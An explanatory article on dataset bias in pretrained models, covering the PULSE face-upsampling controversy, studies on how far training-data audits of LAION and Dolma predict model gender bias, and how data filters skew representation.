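# Dataset bias in pretrained models: why auditing the composition of training data is not enough

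## What dataset bias means, and how the dispute over it began

Dataset bias is a skew in the data a machine-learning model learns from. Some people appear in the data far more often than others, or appear mostly in certain roles, and the model's outputs may show the same pattern. The problem matters most for pretrained models. A developer trains such a model once on a very large general dataset, and other people then adapt it to many uses, so one skewed dataset can affect everything they build on it. Researchers broadly accept that training data shape what a model does, but they disagree about how much anyone can learn by counting who and what the data contain. That disagreement reached the wider public in June 2020, in an argument on Twitter about a blurred photograph of Barack Obama.

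### How developers make a pretrained model

Developers first gather text or images in bulk, mostly from the web. They then filter out duplicates, spam and material they consider toxic, which can change who is represented in the data. In an entry on algorithmic bias for the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, Abeba Birhane gives the example of blocklists, which remove a disproportionate amount of text by and about minority groups, including the language LGBTQI+ communities use to talk about sexual health.

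Pretraining is the long and expensive stage. A computer runs through the dataset and gradually adjusts the model's internal numbers until the model does well at a general task, such as predicting the next word of a text or producing pictures that resemble those in the dataset. Post-training then changes the model's behaviour using a smaller set of material, such as worked examples or people's ratings of its answers. In deployment, a company or researcher puts the model into a product and decides what it is for.

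Bias can enter at any of these points. Birhane notes that a developer who tunes a model for overall accuracy can overlook poor results for a small group. Stinson (2022), in *Fuck the Algorithm*, adds a stage before data collection, the choice of problem, and cites a 2016 attempt to predict "criminality" from photographs of faces. Even if the researchers had balanced those photographs by race or age, the labels would still have reflected whom the courts had chosen to convict.

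### The basic terms

Dataset composition means who and what appears in a training set, how often, and alongside what else. In a set of portraits, for example, it includes the share that show Black women. A data audit means examining those contents by counting, labelling or reading samples. A small audit might consist of drawing a thousand of the portraits at random and tallying the faces by gender and skin tone.

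Representation bias exists when a group appears more or less often than a chosen target share, so it depends on which target is chosen. The Verge's *What a machine learning tool that turns Obama white can (and can't)* (2020) pointed out that a set of faces that matched the population of the United Kingdom would be mostly white. Such a set has no representation bias if the target is the national population, but a lot if the target is equal shares. Under either target, a model trained on it would do better on white faces.

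Association bias exists when a dataset links one group to a trait, job or object more strongly than it links another. Suppose a collection has 1,000 captions about women and 1,000 about men, and "nurse" appears in 60 of the captions about women and 10 of those about men. The two groups are equally represented, but "nurse" appears in six times as many captions about women.

"Bias" has a moral sense as well as a statistical one. Stinson, following earlier work by Batya Friedman and Helen Nissenbaum, separates the value-neutral bias of statistics from bias that amounts to unfair discrimination, and uses alphabetical order to show how one can turn into the other. In the 2000 US census, 6.8% of people who identified as Asian or Pacific Islander had surnames beginning with X, Y or Z, compared with 0.75% of white people. When Toronto-area school boards filled online classes alphabetically in 2020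 and ran short of teachers, the children at the end of the alphabet waited two extra weeks for lessons to start. Most of those whose names began with Z were Chinese-Canadian. Stinson also once supervised an exam for which students were assigned to halls alphabetically, and almost all the students in that hall were Asian. This disadvantaged nobody, because every hall had the same desks and lighting. The same kind of skew can therefore be unjust in one setting and harmless in another, and counting surnames does not show which it is.

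When bias causes harm, researchers sort the harm into two kinds. Allocative harm is the loss of something like a job, loan or service. Birhane's entry mentions an Amazon recruitment algorithm that penalised women. Representational harm is being demeaned, stereotyped or left out, as when Google's photo app labelled Black people as "gorillas".

### What PULSE does with a blurred face

The Obama picture was made with PULSE, a system from Duke University that turns small, blurred pictures of faces into sharp ones (Menon, Damian et al., 2020). At the most extreme setting, it turns an image 16 pixels square into one 1,024 pixels square, so each original pixel has to become 4,096. No method can recover the missing detail with certainty, because many different faces shrink to the same few pixels. PULSE therefore invents a face that fits those pixels. It relies on StyleGAN, an image generator that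 the chip company Nvidia had already trained on Flickr-Faces-HQ (FFHQ), a set of 70,000 photographs from Flickr. StyleGAN turns a list of numbers, called a latent code, into a portrait of someone who does not exist.

PULSE begins with a random latent code, generates the corresponding face, shrinks that face to the size of the blurred input and measures how far the two small pictures differ. It then adjusts the code to reduce the difference, aiming to bring it below a small threshold. It does this 100 times, which takes about five seconds. The Duke team confined the search to the surface of a sphere, where codes tend to give realistic faces. The match between the few pixels of the small pictures is the procedure's only check that the new face looks like the person in the original photograph.

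On 19 June 2020 a Twitter user posted a version of the code that anyone could run. The next day another user gave it a pixelated but still recognisable image of Obama, and it returned a man with white skin, blue eyes and brown hair. Robert Ness, a machine-learning scientist, then ran the code on photographs of himself and of congresswoman Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez. Both results looked Caucasian, according to The Register's *Once again, racial biases show up in AI image databases* (2020).

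### The exchange between LeCun and Gebru

Andrey Kurenkov recounted the argument that followed in a 2020 article for The Gradient, an online AI magazine. It began on 21 June, when Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Facebook and a winner of the Turing Award in computing, wrote, "ML systems are biased when data is biased." He said PULSE made everyone look white because FFHQ contained mainly pictures of white people, and that the exact same system, trained on a dataset from Senegal, would make everyone look African.

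Timnit Gebru, who co-led Google's team on ethical AI and had helped expose racial and gender gaps in commercial face analysis, answered the same day: "You can't just reduce harms caused by ML to dataset bias." She pointed LeCun to a tutorial she had just given with her colleague Emily Denton, and asked him to listen to people from marginalised communities. According to Khari Johnson's report in VentureBeat that week, Gebru and Denton argued in the tutorial that fairness is about society as well as datasets and mathematics.

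Other researchers objected on technical grounds. Yoav Goldberg replied that some systems are biased regardless of the data, and that models can amplify a small skew into a larger one. El Mahdi El Mhamdi argued that the measure of error would matter even if the training data covered the whole American population. A system that minimised average error would make almost everyone look white, he said, while one that minimised median error might produce more Black faces. Sara Hooker later argued more generally that model design contributes to bias. LeCun held that bias entered older systems through hand-designed features, but that modern networks learn their own features from raw input, which leaves data as the main source. He recommended showing the network each category equally often during training, which Alex Rubinsteyn said was also an algorithmic choice.

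On 22 June LeCun posted a thread of 17 tweets that narrowed his claim. He wrote that if he had meant to reduce everything to data, he would have said that systems are biased *only* when data is biased. The thread listed five causes of societal bias: the data and how people collect and format them, the design of the features, the model's architecture, its training objective, and how it is deployed. He said his point about data held "in the particular case of this specific work". He ended by asking for a non-emotional discussion, and Gebru withdrew.

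Much of the anger that followed was about manners and standing. Critics said LeCun had lectured an expert on her own subject and policed her tone, while defenders thought he was arguing in good faith. *Insiders and Outsiders in Research on Machine Learning and Society* (2021) treats the episode as a contest over whether lived experience counts as knowledge in the field. LeCun had also written that bias matters far more in a deployed product than in an academic paper. Deborah Raji, who studies accountability in AI, told The Verge that this ignored research's role in setting norms for engineers. LeCun denied ever suggesting that research has no such role.

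The two opening statements are compatible, because LeCun was explaining a statistical skew in one system's outputs, while Gebru was talking about harms, which also depend on who uses a system and whom they use it on.

### What the Duke team found

Menon and colleagues responded by adding a section on bias to their paper, along with a model card, a short standard document that describes a model's intended uses and limits. They considered four explanations. The first was that the sphere excluded people of colour, but they tried spheres of different sizes and saw no effect. The second was that the search missed suitable faces that StyleGAN could have produced. If so, trying enough random starting points should have turned them up, but this made no difference either. However, the artist Mario Klingemann had told The Verge that he got more varied faces from the same StyleGAN and the same pixelated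 Obama by starting the search from different places. The disagreement is hard to settle because the paper gives no figures for this test and Klingemann showed only a few pictures.

Their third idea was that PULSE might fail more often to find any match for people of colour. They tested PULSE on 100 faces per racial group from FairFace, a dataset balanced by race, with five attempts at each face. PULSE found a face that matched the input when shrunk for 79.2% of Black subjects, 83.4% of white subjects and 90.2% of Latino or Hispanic subjects, with the other groups at about 87%. These figures count matches of any race, so a white face produced from Obama's photograph would be a success. The Duke team used FairFace only for testing; the generator was still the one Nvidia had trained on FFHQ. PULSE succeeded less often for white subjects than for most other groups, so differences in success rate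 cannot explain the whitening, and the paper does not treat them as the main cause.

That left StyleGAN as the possible source of the bias. An earlier study by Joni Salminen and colleagues had found that 72.6% of the faces StyleGAN generates are white, 13.8% Asian, 10.1% Black and 3.4% Indian. Menon and colleagues concluded that PULSE inherits this skew. On the project's web page, they said the skew probably came from the training set, though there could be other factors they did not know of. Menon told The Register that they had missed the problem because they had tested PULSE on a set of celebrity portraits that was about 90% white.

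### Three claims in one

The argument treated three claims as one: that data cause the bias, that fixing the data would remove it, and that inspecting the data is enough to find it. One of these can be true without the others. Skewed data might cause a bias that balanced data would not remove, if the method is also biased, and a count might predict a bias well without being its whole cause.

LeCun was largely right that the data caused PULSE's errors, though the method also contributed. In *Fairness for Image Generation with Uncertain Sensitive Attributes* (2021), Jalal, Karmalkar and colleagues trained a generator on animal pictures, 80% dogs and 20% cats, and used PULSE to restore blurred images. It turned 101 of 125 cats into dogs, but only 10 of 500 dogs into cats. When they reversed the proportions, it turned nearly every dog into a cat, so the data clearly set the direction of the error.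 But a different method, Posterior Sampling, got 70 cats and 59 dogs wrong using the same 80% dog generator. Those error counts are close, although the error rate was still much higher for cats because there were fewer of them.

A method can make a skew in the data worse. Suppose dogs are four times as common as cats in the data, but a cat picture is twice as likely as a dog picture to produce a particular blurred image. The odds are then two to one that the image shows a dog. A method that always returns the most likely answer will return a dog. If no blurred image is more cat-like than this one, the method will never return a cat, even though cats make up a fifth of the data. Posterior Sampling instead draws an answer at random according to the odds, so it would return a cat for this image one time in three.

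Retraining can test whether better data would remove the bias. In *Benchmarking the Fairness of Image Upsampling Methods*, Laszkiewicz, Daunhawer and colleagues (2024) trained PULSE and other methods on two datasets: FairFace, with about 87,000 faces spread almost evenly over seven racial categories, and a subset of about 20,000 faces, more than 80% of them white. They used an automatic classifier to check whether each restored face kept the race of the original. PULSE's error rate was 65% with the skewed data and 59% with the balanced data. DDRM, which uses a different kind of generator, improved from 68% to 36%. Posterior Sampling improved only from 33% to 31%, but its error rate with skewed data was still lower than PULSE's with balanced data. The balanced set was also more than four times as large, so some of the gains may come from size.

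Retraining on balanced data did spread the errors of PULSE and every other method more evenly across the groups, but none passed a statistical test for equal treatment. When inputs were so blurred that they carried no information about race, PULSE trained on the skewed data turned almost all of them into white faces. After retraining on the balanced data, it produced no white faces, and the classifier labelled nearly every output Southeast Asian or Latino.

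An audit of FFHQ would have given the Duke team good reason to worry about bias before anyone gave PULSE a picture of Obama. Johnson mentions an analysis of part of the dataset that found far more white men and women than Black women. Such a count shows the likely direction of the skew, but it could not have shown the size, since PULSE and Posterior Sampling made very different errors from the same cat and dog images. An audit of FairFace would have found seven groups of nearly equal size and no sign of the faces PULSE went on to produce.

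## What a data audit measures, and how well it predicts a model's bias

The faces in FFHQ would have been quick to count because its pictures are portraits. But most large pretrained models learn from hundreds of millions of captioned pictures, or trillions of words, with no record of who is in them. To audit such a collection, a researcher obtains the data, labels the people or terms of interest, counts how often they appear together, and compares the counts with a reference, such as an equal split or the national workforce.

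Few audits test whether their counts predict the bias of a finished model. Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025) tested this for images in *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M*, and Thaler, Köksal and colleagues (2024) tested it for text in *How Far Can Bias Go?* In both, simple counts of gender predicted a good deal of the model's bias.

### Getting and labelling the data

Girrbach and colleagues studied LAION-400M, a set of about 400 million captioned images that the non-profit LAION gathered from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. LAION distributes links to the images rather than the images, and some links stop working every year. The team's copy, downloaded in September 2022, held 90.7% of the original image-caption pairs.

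Captions seldom give the gender or race of the people in a picture, and there were too many people for human annotators to label. The team therefore used an object detector to draw a box around each person in every image, which produced 277 million boxes. A human annotator checked 200 images and found the boxes correct in 82.5% of them. In 10%, the detector had boxed something that was not a person, and in 7.5% it had missed somebody. The team dropped every box with a side shorter than 30 pixels, because automatic gender labels did not reliably match human ones below that size. That left about 200 million boxes in 108 million images.

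To label gender, they sorted a sample of three million boxes into "female", "male", "mixed" or "unclear" using three AI models that read both images and text. They trained a classifier on 100,000 of these boxes, mostly ones on which all three models agreed, and used it to label the whole dataset. They built a second classifier for seven categories of race and ethnicity: Black, East Asian, Latino, Middle Eastern, South Asian, Southeast Asian and White. They trained it on pictures whose captions contained a country or term associated with a category, and only if all three models also chose that category from the picture.

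On test pictures held out from this process, the gender classifier was right 97.2% of the time and the race classifier 87.4%. These figures are inflated because the test pictures were mostly ones that three other models had already agreed on. On two existing datasets with human labels, the gender classifier scored 95% and 90%, though the team thinks about a tenth of the human labels in the second dataset are wrong.

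### What the counts found in LAION

Men appear in about 42% of the boxes and women in 35%; the rest are mixed or unclear. White people appear in about 28%, roughly four times the share for Black people, the next largest group. In more than half of the boxes, the classifier found no clear sign of race or ethnicity.

To look for association bias, the team searched the captions for 63 words related to crime. They then compared each group's share of the matching images with its share of the whole dataset, so that a group's small size would not hide a strong association. Middle Eastern people's share of the matching images was about three times their share of the dataset (206% higher). The share was 51% higher for Black people and 57% higher for men, but 22% lower for both White and East Asian people. Captions were also more often negative in tone for men (33%) than for women (21%), and most often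 for Middle Eastern people (40%).

Such a count shows only that a word and a person appear in the same pair. The list includes "prosecution", "acquittal" and "battery", so the count will include some lawyers and probably some captions about electrical batteries. This makes it a rough measure of how web authors portray people. It is a better measure of what a model learns from, because a model trained on a politician's photograph with the word "terrorist" in the caption gets the same pairing whether the politician is a suspect or is condemning an attack.

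Birhane and Prabhu (2021) audited LAION-400M in *Multimodal datasets* and found pornography, depictions of rape, ethnic slurs and malign stereotypes. Birhane, Prabhu and colleagues (2023), in *Into the LAION's Den*, then measured how common hateful text was and whether it became more common as the dataset grew. They sampled 3.2 million captions from LAION-400M and 12.8 million from LAION-2B-en, a later set of about two billion English image-caption pairs. They used a program called pysentimiento to score each caption from 0 to 1 for hatefulness, for aggression and for whether it targeted a particular group or person.

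The share of captions scoring above 0.5 on any of the three was 0.298% in the smaller dataset and 0.344% in the larger. That is a relative rise of about 15%, or 12% on the most cautious reading of the sampling error. The larger dataset's rate amounts to at least 7.9 million captions. LAION also supplies a safety score for each image. About 6% of the images flagged as unsafe had hateful captions, compared with 0.24% of the others. But some inoffensive images had captions describing sexual violence against women, which an audit of the images alone would have missed.

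Birhane and colleagues conclude that scale makes hateful content worse, but their comparison does not isolate size. LAION had also loosened the filter that checks whether a caption matches its image, and they suggest that it may have drawn on lower-quality parts of Common Crawl. The count also depends on what pysentimiento classifies as hate. It gave a hatefulness score of 0.90 out of 1 to a political headline claiming that Biden's spending would go to illegal immigrants, which some readers would call hateful and others merely partisan.

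Birhane, Dehdashtian and colleagues (2024), in *The Dark Side of Dataset Scaling*, later tested how 14 models trained on the two datasets classified portraits of people. With more training data, the models were less likely to label people as apes. The large models were more likely to label people as criminals, with the probability rising by 65% for Black men and 69% for Latino men, but in some of the small models it fell. Mozilla Foundation (2024) announced that larger datasets make models more likely to classify people of colour as criminals, which does not hold for all of the models tested. Nobody could have predicted these results from the 15% rise in hateful captions.

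### How much of a model's bias the counts predict

Girrbach and colleagues made a more direct comparison, word by word. They took about 2,600 words for social roles and traits, such as "sailor", "client" and "homeowner". To measure the dataset's gender bias for each word, they found the captions that contained it, kept those whose pictures showed only women or only men, and calculated the percentage of those pictures that showed women.

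They then measured the bias of two kinds of model. CLIP is a type of model that learns to match images with captions, and developers use it for classification, search and data filtering. It turns each picture or piece of text into a list of numbers, and it gives similar lists to a picture and a caption that belong together. For each word, the team calculated:

bias = (average similarity to pictures of women − average similarity to pictures of men) ÷ standard deviation of all the similarities

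A positive result means CLIP places the word closer to women. Stable Diffusion, the other model, generates pictures from text. The team prompted it with each word, as in "A picture of a sailor", and aimed for 100 pictures per word that each showed one person of clear gender. They then calculated the percentage that showed women.

Each word now had a data bias and a model bias, and the team drew the straight line that best predicted model bias from data bias. They report how accurate the predictions were as R-squared. Without the counts, the best guess for every word's model bias is the average model bias. If the squared errors of those guesses add up to 100, and the squared errors of the predictions from the line add up to 36, R-squared is 1 − 36/100, or 0.64.

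The two versions of Stable Diffusion scored 0.64 and 0.63. A CLIP model scored 0.57, 0.64 or 0.71, depending on which set of pictures the team used to represent women and men, and 11 other CLIP models showed a similar pattern. The claim that counts predict 60–70% of gender bias in these models is based on these scores.

R-squared describes differences between words, so that claim does not mean that 60–70% of the bias for "sailor" comes from the counts, or that balancing the data would remove that much. R-squared also overstates how close the predictions are, because it is based on squared errors. At an R-squared of 0.64, the typical error is still 60% of what it would be without the counts. R-squared can also be high when there is a large overall shift between the data and the model's output. For example, it would still be perfect if a generator showed women 20 percentage points less often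 than the data for every word.

The remaining 30–40% probably has several sources. Girrbach and colleagues point to indirect associations, which their method does not count. Suppose "midwife" appears mostly in captions of pictures without people, but often alongside "pregnancy", which often appears with pictures of women. A model could learn to link midwives with women even though the direct count for "midwife" is close to zero. They also suggest that training may amplify some biases, and that the relationship between data bias and model bias may not be linear, though fitting a curve instead of a straight line added only one to three percentage points.

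Some of the gap must also come from the measurements. R-squared for the same CLIP model rose from 0.57 to 0.71 when the team changed only the test pictures. Wrong gender labels add more noise, as does the limited number of generated pictures. If a generator shows women half the time, the percentage of women in a batch of 100 will typically be off by about five points. The true link between data and model could therefore be stronger than the published figures. The counts also predicted bias in Stable Diffusion, even though its developers trained it on parts of a different, larger web dataset, LAION-5B.

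These findings all concern gender. The team also tried to predict racial bias, but the results were inconclusive because too few of the words appeared often enough with people who were not white. The shortage of such people in the dataset therefore also made it harder to study the dataset's effect on them.

### From the Dolma corpus to OLMo

Thaler and colleagues studied OLMo 7B, a language model that the Allen Institute for AI trained on Dolma, a public corpus of about three trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). For each of 220 occupations, they retrieved a sample of 100,000 documents that mentioned it and counted how often the occupation appeared in the same sentence as a female word, such as "she", or a male word, such as "he" or "uncle". Only 28 of the 220 appeared more often with female words. "Homemaker" had the highest female share, at 84.8%.

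How skewed the corpus looks depends on what it is compared with. The team scored each sector by its average distance from an even split, where 0 means 50:50 and 0.5 means all one gender. Construction scored 0.37, equivalent to a split of 87 to 13. Healthcare support scored 0.01, which makes it look like the fairest sector. But women hold most caregiving jobs in the United States, so an even split under-represents them relative to the workforce. Text that mentions men more often overall will bring traditionally female jobs close to 50:50.

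To measure the model's bias, the team had OLMo continue sentence openings such as "On a typical day, the plumber". For each occupation, they generated 50 texts with every combination of 23 prompts and four settings for how the model picks its next word. They kept only texts that mentioned a single gender. The percentage of these texts that were about women correlated strongly with the percentage in Dolma, whichever prompt or setting they used. The model's percentage was on average 8.5 percentage points lower than the corpus's, so its outputs were somewhat more skewed than its data.

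The Allen Institute also released two post-trained versions. OLMo SFT was trained on examples of instructions and good answers, and OLMo Instruct was also trained on pairs of better and worse answers. Both mentioned women more often than Dolma does, by 10.5 points for SFT and 27.1 for Instruct. The correlation with Dolma fell to moderate or low, although mentions of women still increased less for jobs traditionally held by men than for other jobs.

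Thaler and colleagues looked for an explanation in the post-training data. The SFT examples had 61% male words and 39% female, which is more balanced than Dolma. In the Instruct data, the preferred answers leaned less towards men than the rejected ones did. Both findings fit the direction of the change. But both datasets still leaned male, while Instruct over-represented women in most occupations, which nobody would have predicted by counting words in the data. Some of the difference between versions may also come from the wording of the prompts, since the base model completed sentences while the tuned models answered requests such as "Describe a specific person who is a plumber".

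The distance score hides this reversal. Dolma and Instruct both average 0.25, although Dolma leans towards men and Instruct mostly towards women.

### The case for auditing the data

These results make a strong case for counting what is in the training data. In two kinds of image model, a single percentage for each word predicted most of the variation in measured gender bias, even though it came from imperfect labels and used no knowledge of how the model works. A similar count tracked the outputs of a language model. Since these counts are crude, more refined ones should predict bias better.

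An audit can also come before training, when a developer can change the data most easily. Tests of a finished model cover only the prompts someone thinks to try, while an audit can count thousands of roles at once and find hateful captions that nobody would have thought to look for. Many developers may build on the same dataset, so a single audit can serve them all. Without access to the training data, researchers have had to compare models with labour statistics. If women make up 10% of the engineers a model shows and 16% of those in the workforce, researchers can't tell from that comparison whether the model exaggerated the imbalance in its data or reproduced it accurately.

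Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, partly support this case by criticising developers for correcting models after training instead of finding out why a bias arose. But they also set a harder test than a good fit, which is whether developers can choose training data that produces a desired result. For example, a developer might want an image generator to show women in each profession as often as US labour statistics do. They write that using the target percentage of women in the training data does not work, and that no training method yet produces the desired result.

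Girrbach and colleagues do not answer that question either, because they fitted their line to existing models. It shows that words with more skewed counts tend to have more skewed outputs, but not what would happen if someone changed the counts. A fairer test would be to fit the line on one model, forecast the biases of another before training it, and then check the forecast. The similar results across 12 CLIP models give some reason to expect this to work for models of the same kind. The change in OLMo after post-training suggests that a forecast from the pretraining data alone would fail for a chatbot.

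### Problems with the labels

Every count depends on its labels, and the labels for race are unreliable. Girrbach and colleagues had two people label 648 of the pictures and measured their agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two people agree only as often as they would by chance and 1 when they always agree. Kappa for race and ethnicity was 0.654. If the annotators had used seven categories and "unclear" equally often, that would mean they gave the same label to about 70% of the pictures. The classifier's agreement with the annotators averaged 0.638, almost as high as their agreement with each other. A better classifier would not help much, because people do not agree on who belongs in these categories.

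Disagreement was high among the White, Latino and Middle Eastern categories, and people labelled Middle Eastern had the strongest association with crime words. The classifier learned that category from pictures whose captions mentioned the region, so it may have learned to use clothing or settings as well as faces. The team saw that the gender classifier similarly relied on clothes when most of the person was hidden. If the race classifier tends to label people in news photographs of war as Middle Eastern because of their surroundings, it would exaggerate the link with crime. Accepting only confident labels did not change the team's conclusions, but this would not remove mistakes the classifier makes with high confidence.

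The labels also record how people look to others, which may differ from how they describe themselves. This is arguably the right thing to measure when tracing a model's bias, since an image model can learn only from appearance and captions, but it is a poor guide to who is in the data. Both studies use only two genders, which Girrbach and colleagues acknowledge contributes to the erasure of non-binary people. They release the race and gender labels only on request, because someone could use them for surveillance or profiling.

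Audits can also mislabel text. Thaler and colleagues' method counts "The surgeon thanked her" as a mention of a female surgeon, whatever the surgeon's gender. Hate speech detectors can be biased too. Birhane and colleagues cite earlier work in which classifiers flagged tweets in African-American English as abusive far more often than other tweets. An audit that relied on such a classifier could record a group's ordinary speech as hate.

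### Datasets that outsiders cannot audit

LAION and Dolma are unusual because anyone can examine them. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) scored 13 companies on what they disclosed about their main models. Five of the 100 questions concerned the properties of the training data: its size, its mix of languages, its mix of subject areas, whether any outside party had access to it, and whether the company described it well enough for others to reproduce it. The average score on these five was 15%, and only IBM received full marks. Eight companies scored zero, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI. Alibaba, DeepSeek and Meta disclosed only the size.

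Companies did somewhat better on how they acquired their data, with an average of 31%, but only IBM named the sources it had licensed. Wan and colleagues think copyright lawsuits discourage openness, since a list of sources could help the people suing. They add that IBM's score shows disclosure is possible. The average for the whole index fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 41 in 2025, though the questions also became stricter.

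The index, published in December 2025, covers models that were current that May. Even its questions about data don't cover the people in a dataset. A company could report the dataset's size, languages and subject areas without revealing how often women or Black people appear, or what they appear alongside. An outsider would need access to the data to find that out.

Auditing a dataset is expensive even for researchers who have access to it. LAION-2B-en takes up 6.2 terabytes, and Birhane and colleagues could not afford to download and check all its images. They note that large datasets take less work to gather than to examine, and that large companies tend to gather them while researchers with few resources examine them. They want companies to audit their own data but consider independent audits more credible, and they call for public funding for the computing power these need.

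The evidence that counts predict bias therefore comes from open models, most of them small or several years old. Thaler and colleagues expect closed datasets to contain comparable biases, which is plausible because their developers also draw heavily on the web. But commercial chatbots also go through extensive post-training on data that their developers rarely publish, and post-training weakened the link between OLMo and its corpus.

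## How filtering changes who appears in the training data

LAION-400M's developers had already discarded most of the image-caption pairs they collected when Girrbach and colleagues counted the people in the dataset. Almost every large dataset goes through similar filtering. A filter can remove one group more than another without using race or gender labels if it relies on a proxy, a feature such as slang that carries information about group membership. An audit of the raw data can therefore find a different mix of people than an audit of the finished dataset.

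### Removing sexual and violent pictures

OpenAI ran into this problem while preparing data for DALL-E 2, an image generator, and described it in a 2022 post. The company had hundreds of millions of captioned pictures from the internet. It trained classifiers to recognise sexual and violent ones and set them to remove anything doubtful, because teaching a model something later is easier than making it forget. The filters removed about 5% of the dataset, and most of those pictures did not break OpenAI's content rules.

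To check the filters, OpenAI trained two versions of GLIDE, an earlier image generator, with the same settings, one on the full data and one on the filtered data. The filtered-data model produced less explicit and violent material, as intended. But for the prompt "a ceo", the full-data model generated more men than women, and the filtered-data model generated almost only men.

OpenAI counted words in the captions before and after filtering. The filters had cut the frequency of "woman" by 14% and of "man" by 6%. The company suspected two causes. The original pictures may have shown women in sexualised contexts more often than men, and the classifiers may have been more likely to flag women.

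These cuts look too small to explain the CEO pictures on their own. If the two words had been equally common at first, the share for "woman" would have fallen only from 50% to 47.8%. The filters may have removed an especially large share of the pictures of businesswomen, or the model may have amplified a small change. OpenAI did not publish how many captions were about CEOs or how many men and women its models drew, so outsiders cannot tell which.

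### How OpenAI corrected the skew

OpenAI left the deleted pictures out and gave more weight in training to the remaining pictures that resembled them. In the post's example, a dataset has 100 pictures each of cats and dogs, and a filter removes half the cats and three-quarters of the dogs. That leaves 50 cats and 25 dogs, so a generator trained on them would probably draw more cats. Counting each dog picture twice during training gives the two animals equal weight again.

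Real datasets have no label for every feature a filter might affect, so OpenAI calculated the weights automatically. It trained a classifier on equal numbers of pictures from the unfiltered and filtered datasets, and had it estimate which dataset each picture came from. The weight for a picture was:

weight = P(unfiltered | image) ÷ P(filtered | image)

The two terms are the classifier's probabilities that the picture came from the unfiltered or the filtered dataset. A picture with a probability of 0.8 for "unfiltered" gets a weight of 0.8 ÷ 0.2, or 4. In the example, dogs make up half of the unfiltered pictures and a third of the filtered ones. A classifier that could recognise only the species would give a dog picture a probability of 0.6 and a weight of 1.5. It would give a cat picture a probability of about 0.43 and a weight of 0.75, so each dog picture would again count twice as much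 as each cat picture.

The method needs a fairly crude classifier. Every picture in the filtered dataset is also in the unfiltered one, so a classifier that had learned the filter's exact rule would give all the remaining pictures the same weight. OpenAI used a simple classifier that could detect only broad categories.

With the weights applied, "man" and "woman" were both within about 1% of their original frequency. OpenAI also trained the filtered model further with the weights, and its pictures became much more like those of the unfiltered model. But the unfiltered model already drew more male than female CEOs. OpenAI considered that bias a harder problem and left it out of this work, but later tried to reduce it by changing users' prompts. The weights also cannot restore content that appeared only in the deleted pictures.

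### Keeping pictures that match their captions

Another common filter uses a CLIP model to score how well a picture matches its caption and discards any pair that scores below a threshold. LAION lowered this threshold from 0.3 for LAION-400M to 0.28 for LAION-2B-en.

Hong, Kohno and colleagues (2024), in *Who's in and who's out?*, measured the effect of this filtering on CommonPool, which the DataComp project released without it so that researchers could compare filters. They took a version with 12.8 million pairs and kept the top 30%, those scoring above 0.243. They then ran Amazon's face-analysis software on 100,000 of the pictures and studied the roughly 11,000 in which it found exactly one face. Before filtering, the software labelled 42.1% more faces male than female; after filtering, it labelled 63.9% more male. The share of faces labelled female fell from about 41% to 38%.

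Hong and colleagues call this exclusion amplification, meaning that the filter removes a larger proportion of a group that was already scarce. Language followed the same pattern. English accounted for 35.5% of a sample of captions, and 48% of the English pairs passed the filter. Since only 30% of all pairs passed, English would make up about 57% of the filtered dataset. Pairs from websites with non-Western country domains were less likely to pass, probably in part because OpenAI trained this CLIP model on English captions. When the team looked only at English captions, the gap between Western and non-Western countries was smaller, and pairs from some non-Western countries passed at high rates.

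Exclusion amplification did not hold for race. The team labelled the same faces by comparing them with photographs of people who had reported their own race. This method classed 66.8% of the faces as White, but faces classed as Black or Latino passed filtering more often than those classed as White. Faces classed as Asian passed least often.

An audit of captions alone would have missed that the filter removed female faces more often than male ones. Captions containing "woman" or "women" passed 61% of the time, twice the overall rate. Both results can be true because a picture of a woman need not have either word in its caption. A caption audit would have revealed other losses, since captions with words such as "gay", "lesbian" and "transgender" passed much less often than those with other identity words. The filter also changed gender associations, since captions with "technology" or "career"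 passed more often if they also mentioned men than if they mentioned women.

CLIP may keep more pictures of some groups because those pictures come from websites that write better captions. Hong and colleagues do not claim that it rejects pictures because of who is in them. The filtered dataset is equally skewed either way, but improving captions would help only if poor captions were the cause.

A different image filter can favour different people. The LAION-Aesthetics Predictor scores pictures on how attractive they are. According to *The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment* (2026), pictures whose captions mention women are more likely to score at least 6.5, while those whose captions mention men, LGBTQ+ people, Jews or Muslims are more likely to score below that. Developers use quality filters such as CLIP to improve performance, but Wang, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues (2025) warn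 in *Scaling Pre-training to One Hundred Billion Data for Vision Language Models* that these filters may reduce a dataset's cultural diversity.

### Deleting pages that contain a forbidden word

For text, the best-documented case is C4, a corpus of 365 million English web pages used to train the language model T5. One of its filters deleted every page containing any word from a list of "bad" words, such as "sex" and "porn". The list was originally meant to keep such words out of a search engine's autocomplete suggestions.

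Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, compared versions of C4 with and without the blocklist filter. The filter removed 30 million pages, about 8% of the total. To estimate whose writing was removed, the team used a model that had learned from tweets which words are common in areas with different racial and ethnic make-ups. The filter removed 42% of the pages this model labelled African American English and 32% of those it labelled Hispanic-aligned, but only 6.2% of those it labelled White-aligned.

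In a sample of 100,000 removed pages, only 31% belonged to largely sexual clusters. Others were about medicine, law or politics. The team also read a sample of 50 removed pages that mentioned "lesbian" or "gay", and judged 22% and 36%, respectively, to be inoffensive or non-sexual. Among these pages, the blocklist mostly removed what its users wanted removed, but it also removed discussions of same-sex marriage.

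The dialect figures are less certain than they look, because the model often mislabels pages. For *Data Caricatures* (2025), Deas, Vente and colleagues asked three native speakers of African American Language, the paper's term for the dialect, to read C4 pages that the same model had labelled as that dialect. The readers found features of the dialect in 45% of the pages to which the model gave a probability between 0.5 and 0.6, but in only 23% of those above 0.9. Many of the pages without these features were lists of search terms and the names of artists such as Lil Wayne. Some of the 42% was therefore not African American English.

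The blocklist also explains only part of the shortage. Deas and colleagues found that pages with this label made up 0.07% of C4 and would have made up just 0.11% without the blocklist. They think the choice of sources may matter more than filtering, since transcripts of everyday speech are rare online. They also found that the blocklist removed many texts that the readers considered stereotyped or inappropriate, as its users intended.

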